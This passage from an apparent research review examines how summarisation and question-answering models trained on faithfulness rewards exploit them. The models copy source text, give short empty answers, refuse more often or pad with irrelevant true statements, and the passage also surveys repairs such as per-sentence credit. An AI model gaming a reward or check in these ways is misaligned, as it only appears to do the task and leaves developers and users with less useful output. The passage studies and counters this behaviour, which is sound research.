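For three of the four models, ChatGPT preferred the older summaries more often, mainly because they contained more detail. The study had no human raters. It did not use AlignScore to choose the pairs, but AlignScore is a trained entailment checker like SummaC-Conv, so the two may miss some of the same errors.

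In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) add errors to summaries themselves, so they don't need a metric to decide which summary is better. A program replaces names and other entities in a reference summary with false ones, and a language model then paraphrases some of its sentences while adding unsupported details. The original serves as the preferred summary and the damaged version as the rejected one. Both cover much the same content, so a model can't learn to tell them apart just by favouring short summaries.

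Lakara and colleagues had GPT-4o split each summary into simple statements and calculate the share that the source supports. They tested Qwen2.5 models of four sizes:

| Parameters | Before training | Trained to imitate references | Trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

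DPO helped the small models most, and for the two larger ones it was no better than imitating references. Even for the smallest model, the gain over imitation was about as large as the reported standard deviation of 0.04. Because short summaries tended to score higher, Lakara and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate completeness on a scale from 1 to 5, using the reference summary as a guide. Those ratings stayed nearly the same or rose, so there is no sign that the models raised their scores by leaving things out. However, the researchers used the same kind of GPT-4o faithfulness score to choose which saved version of each model to keep, which may inflate the results a little.

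Stronger evidence comes from a medical study in which clinicians counted errors without knowing which model had written each summary. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), models summarised hospital notes for patients. An automatic detector marked doubtful phrases in a draft, and the model revised them. DPO training then used the revision as the preferred summary and the draft as the rejected one. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the clinicians counted 29 errors before training and 15 after. Their average relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, so the model didn't improve just by becoming vague.

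Training the same model to imitate clinicians' summaries raised the count to 57. Clinicians also use records other than the notes, so their summaries contain details that the notes do not support, just as XSum's references contain details that the articles do not support. DPO reduced unsupported additions from 21 to 7 but left contradictions at 8. These counts are small, and the main results give only the better of two detectors for each method.

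Rewarding only usefulness creates the opposite problem to rewarding only entailment. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) train a model to keep a running summary of a long text or conversation for another program to use. They reward a summary for making later answers easier to predict. A model could also earn this reward by inventing plausible details, so they add a second reward that is higher when the summary carries more information about the earlier summary and the text just read.

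## How trained models exploit faithfulness rewards, and which repairs work

A summariser can raise its faithfulness score without getting any better at paraphrasing the source, most easily by copying more of it. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested whether published gains in faithfulness came from copying. They used Gigaword, where a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article, and WikiHow, where it summarises a paragraph of instructions.

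They first measured how faithful an ordinary model, trained without any special attention to faithfulness, is at each level of copying. They sorted the training examples into quarters by the share of the reference summary's words that occur in the source, then trained a separate BART model on each quarter. Annotators judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, the model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and annotators judged its summaries faithful 72% of the time. For the model that copied most, the figures were 87% and 89%. The four results form a curve of faithfulness against copying, and a new method improves on plain copying only if it lies above that curve.

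The table shows three other Gigaword models, in per cent. The last column comes from drawing straight lines between the four results.

| Model | Words copied | Faithful | Curve at the same level of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Training on words that DAE accepts | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |

Loss truncation drops the training examples that a model predicts worst, because these often contain unsupported details. Loss truncation and the DAE method both beat the first model, but neither beat the curve, except on WikiHow, where the DAE method did.

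Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from copying, but the Gigaword figures don't support that. Faithfulness barely rises with more copying at this level, so the extra copying alone would add less than a point to the first model's 83.3%. The figures do show that the special methods were unnecessary, since the ordinary model trained on the third quarter of the data was 86.7% faithful and copied less than either of them.

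Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, changed how much a model copies without retraining it. During generation, their method multiplies the probability of a summary by 2^(−n²/h²) for every run of n words that also appears in the source. With h = 4, a copied run of four words halves the probability, and a run of eight divides it by 16. Two separate runs of four divide it by only 4, so the penalty falls mainly on long quotations. Turning the penalty into a reward makes the model copy more.

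People then judged 600 summaries at each setting. As the penalty for copying grew, the share of faithful summaries from a CNN/DailyMail model fell from 91% to 77%. A strong reward for copying raised the share from an XSum model from 45% to 54%. When Dreyer and colleagues compared the two models at the same level of rewording, 84% of the CNN/DailyMail model's summaries were still faithful, compared with 57% of the XSum model's. Copying therefore explains part of the difference, and the unsupported details in XSum's references probably explain much of the rest.

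They also propose an adjusted score, (2F + A)/3, where F is the share of faithful summaries and A measures rewording. On this score, BART, which is 91.2% faithful, ranks above an older system that is 92.5% faithful but copies almost everything. But the weights are a matter of choice, and a system can score well despite many errors. BART scores 56.9 on XSum, where fewer than half of its summaries are faithful, while a system that is faithful two-thirds of the time on CNN/DailyMail scores 50.6.

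### How copying raises a faithfulness reward

These studies compared finished systems, whereas Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, followed models while they trained on a faithfulness reward. The models wrote long answers to questions, using passages retrieved by a search program. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker, here Bespoke-7B, found supported. The study did not test summaries, but a developer could just as well use the same reward for them.

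Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. The others are written sentences, which the model has worded itself. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_w are the shares of copied and written sentences that the checker accepts, then the reward is

R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_w = s_w + ρ(s_c − s_w)

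If copied sentences are supported more often than written ones, R rises with every sentence the model copies instead of writing. Among 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth, human annotators found errors in 12.2% of the written ones and 1.9% of the copied ones, so s_w is 0.878 and s_c is 0.981. An answer with 40% copied sentences has an expected reward of 0.878 + 0.4 × 0.103 = 0.92. Doubling the copied share to 80% raises it to 0.96, even though the written sentences are no more reliable.

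The checker is right to count copied sentences as supported, and people agree. A more accurate checker would not solve this problem, because the fault is in using the share of supported sentences as the goal. This differs from the added phrases that raise a checker's score without adding content, which a more accurate checker could catch.

A model can also raise the reward by writing less, which the formula does not account for. If two of an answer's three sentences are supported, deleting the unsupported one raises the reward from 0.67 to 1.

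### What the models learned

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which here compared each answer's reward with the average for a group of eight answers to the same question. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. "Empty" is the share of supported written sentences that the checker would also accept if given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of the correct short answers that appear in the model's long answer.

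| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

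When trained with the reward alone, the model reached a nearly perfect score by quoting a short passage and stopping. By the end, 81% of its answers contained no sentence it had written itself. The answers also contained over a third less correct information than before.

Copying explains only part of the rise in reward. Before training, the checker accepted about 96% of the model's copied sentences on ASQA. At that acceptance rate, copying every sentence would have raised the reward to about 96%. The rest of the rise must come from the model choosing safer sentences and fewer of them.

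Llama-3.1-8B exploited the reward differently, by giving short, vague answers. Its copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its answers shrank to eight words. The most common sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8%, but its exact match was 0.5%.

### Why penalties move the problem elsewhere

A KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying at the original level. But its refusals more than doubled, and its answers became shorter and emptier. Pham and colleagues used GRPO's usual penalty weight and argue that no other weight would remove the problem. In theory, the best model under such a penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to

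p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀ is the original model and β is the weight. Whatever the weight, an answer with a higher reward becomes more probable relative to the others. A larger β shrinks the harm, but it shrinks the benefit of training too.

The copying penalty subtracts a fixed multiple of the share of copied words from the reward. Pham and colleagues set the multiple so that a copied sentence would earn no more than one in the model's own words. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. A refusal such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer" copies nothing, so it incurs no penalty. Since the reward stayed at 92%, the checker must have accepted most of these refusals as supported.

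DPO avoided the worst of this but still increased copying. Even when the two answers in every pair copied almost equally, copying rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

GRPO also gives every sentence in an answer the same credit, whatever its quality, so it barely distinguishes good sentences from copied ones. Pham and colleagues calculated its effect on answers from the untrained models. Among the sentences whose probability it would change, it would raise the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones, 58.8% of the empty ones and 75.5% of those that were informative, supported and written rather than copied.

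### Giving credit to single sentences

Their repair, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), replaces the reward for a whole answer with a credit for each sentence. A sentence gets nothing if it is copied, if the checker accepts it from the question alone, or if the checker's probability p that the passages support it is 0.5 or less. Otherwise its credit is

1 − ln p / ln 0.5

The credit rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to 0.58 at p = 0.75 and 1 at p = 1, so a sentence that the checker barely accepts gets little credit. The program then subtracts the average credit across all sentences in the eight answers and divides by the standard deviation. A sentence becomes more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative.

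Suppose the question is "What did the council decide about the Harbour Street library?", the passage is the library story, and the eight answers together contain only these four sentences. The probabilities are invented.

| Sentence | Problem | p | Credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the Harbour Street library. | Copied | 0.99 | 0 | −0.58 |
| The council made a decision about the library. | Empty | 0.97 | 0 | −0.58 |
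| The library opened in 1931. | Unsupported | 0.10 | 0 | −0.58 |
| The town has no money for the work the building needs. | None | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1.73 |

The ordinary reward would count three of the four sentences as supported, while ASC raises the probability of only the last one. The example also shows a drawback, because the copied sentence best answers the question.

Pham and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of questions, three of which played no part in training. To judge the results they used models that had not supplied the reward. Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose language model, looked for errors, and the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck counted supported written sentences. These are the averages over the five sets for Qwen3.5-9B:

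| Training | Errors in written sentences | Supported written sentences per answer | Words copied | Empty | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 28% | 5% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| Reward with copying penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 82% | 80% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 13% | 0.2% |

The model has the lowest error rate with the copying penalty because it writes almost nothing that could be wrong. ASC is the only method in the table that lowers the error rate while adding supported content. Across all 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC's median effect was 38% fewer errors per written sentence and 46% more supported written sentences per answer. With ASC, the model never copied more, refused more or wrote more empty sentences than the original model.

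Each test seems necessary. Without the test for copying, the average share of copied words rose to 33%, above the original model's level. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Human annotators found a smaller improvement than Gemma did. For each of 250 questions, they labelled one written sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which model each came from. They judged 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC version's, a reduction of a quarter, compared with the 38% reduction Gemma had found for the same model and question set. Annotators also compared 75 pairs of whole answers. They preferred ASC's answer in 22 pairs and the original model's in 12, and the rest were ties. That difference could be chance, so the safest reading is that ASC did not make the answers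 worse.

ASC has other limits. It counts a close paraphrase as written rather than copied, so a model could learn to change a few words in each copied sentence. Pham and colleagues checked for this and found fewer near-copies than before training in 17 of the 20 combinations. The method also discourages justified refusals. On questions that the original model had rightly declined, Gemma chose the refusal over the ASC-trained model's attempt. Because the tests for support and emptiness both use Bespoke-7B, an error that this checker always misses still earns full credit.

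### What carries over to summaries

The reward formula applies to any text that a program can split into sentences, and the human judgements on Gigaword and CNN/DailyMail suggest that copied wording is more likely to be faithful in summaries too. The collapse during training may be less severe for summarisers, though. Roit and colleagues' largest XSum summariser, trained on an entailment reward with a KL penalty, became much more faithful while copying only somewhat more. An XSum summary is a single sentence, and an article seldom contains a sentence that could serve as its summary.

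Refusing makes little sense for a summariser, since every document can be summarised. The equivalent is a summary so vague that nothing in it could be wrong, such as "The council made a decision." ASC detects such sentences by checking them against the question, but summarisation has no question. A developer could use the document's title instead, but Pham and colleagues did not test this. Length is also a poor warning sign, because summaries are supposed to be short. Measuring how much of the important content the summary keeps would be more useful.

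### Rewarding coverage

FACTS Grounding deals with empty responses by asking separately whether each one meets the user's request. A training reward can include a similar test. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from memory, with a program that checked each statement against web search results. This measures truth and not faithfulness, but the reward has the same weakness, since one correct statement scores as well as fifty. Their full reward is

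R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

where T is the number of statements in the answer and F is the number that the search results support. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 if it does not. The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

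| Reward | Precision | Supported statements per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail made the answers longer and more accurate but less useful, because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term mostly fixed the problem, as long as the weight on detail stayed low. All these results come from automatic judges.

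A summary needs to cover its source. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) measures this coverage with FineSurE, in which a language model lists the document's key facts and finds the summary sentences that express them. A summary that covers more of these facts gets a higher completeness score. Neither this score nor FineSurE's conciseness score measures faithfulness, so a reward would have to combine them with a faithfulness checker.

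A model can still exploit that combination by copying the whole document, because the copy is fully supported and covers every key fact. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a model to summarise the history that an AI agent keeps as its memory, therefore also penalises length. It hides blocks of the history, and a second model tries to reconstruct them using the summary. The reward is the share of the hidden content that the second model recovers, plus the share of its reconstruction that is correct, minus a penalty proportional to the summary's length. This discourages copying everything, because a full copy receives a large penalty, and it discourages vague summaries, because they help the second model recover little.

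Rewarding a model only for coverage encourages it to pad its responses. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found this in tasks other than summarisation, using rewards that count how many checklist items a response covers. Requiring every part of the response to be both necessary and correct reduced the padding.

Checks for such behaviour are often informal. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards summaries for covering the main topics of several documents. Two of its authors read 200 summaries and found none that kept repeating topic words. This check rules out one crude exploit but would not reveal a gradual shift towards copying.

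A different safeguard makes credit for faithfulness depend on success at the task. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to reason about a given text before answering a question. A checker scores each sentence of the reasoning, but these scores count only if the final answer is right, so a model gets no credit for safe but useless sentences alone. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of faithful answers rose from 66% to 80% and the accuracy score from 45 to 62. A summary has no single right answer, but a developer could give credit for faithfulness only if a reader can answer set questions from the summary.

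### Several metrics, other checkers and human labels

Using two metrics makes it harder to exploit the errors of one. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, which trains only on pairs of summaries that SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv rank the same way, also tested the metrics separately. These are the AlignScore results on XSum when both summaries in a pair came from the same search for the most probable wording:

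| Model | Before | SBERTScore only | SummaC-Conv only | Both, all pairs | Both, agreed pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

Using a single metric sometimes made the model worse, while using two together always helped. But both metrics favour copied text, so requiring them to agree does not discourage copying. The study's main results do not include a measure of copying, so it is unclear how much of BART's 25-point gain reflects better writing.

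The same doubt applies when a developer checks the result with a metric that played no part in training. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) used a metric called FENICE to choose among candidate summaries, which raised the score on another metric, FIZZ, from 39.4 to 55.8. Both metrics break a summary into small claims and test them for entailment, so they may well be biased toward the same kinds of summary. Pham and colleagues' results show the problem more clearly. When they trained Qwen3.5-9B on the reward alone, the share of written sentences that the Flan-T5 checker accepted rose from 82.5% to 96.1%. For the Llama model that wrote "A film was made.", it rose from 83.0% to 99.8%. This second checker was right about those sentences, but it could not show that the summaries now contained almost no information.

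A second checker helps catch errors that only the first one makes, but a developer also has to count each summary's copied words, empty sentences, and sentences that are supported by the source but not copied from it. These counts take little computation.

Human labels help only if annotators are asked to judge faithfulness. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* also trained models on people's overall preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. AlignScore fell for all three models, and for BART it fell from 84.9 to 73.1. People who choose the better of two summaries may reward detail and style and overlook an unsupported claim.

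Ladhak and colleagues further trained a FactCC checker on human judgements of faithfulness for summaries from the four models that copy to different degrees. For each article, a selector then chose the summary that copied least among those the checker accepted. On Gigaword, 84.2% of the judgements on the chosen summaries were "faithful", and the summaries took only 64.6% of their words from the source. The ordinary model trained on all the data scored 83.3% and copied 76.1%. On the curve of faithfulness against copying, a model that copies as little as the selector would score 81.7%. The selector is 2.5 points above that, but with 200 articles the gap could still be chance. The selector also lies above the curve on WikiHow.

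FactCC without the new labels did not choose summaries well enough. Better labels could improve the method a lot, because choosing by human judgements gave 98% faithful summaries with about the same level of copying. The models had nearly always written a faithful summary in their own words, but it was hard to identify.
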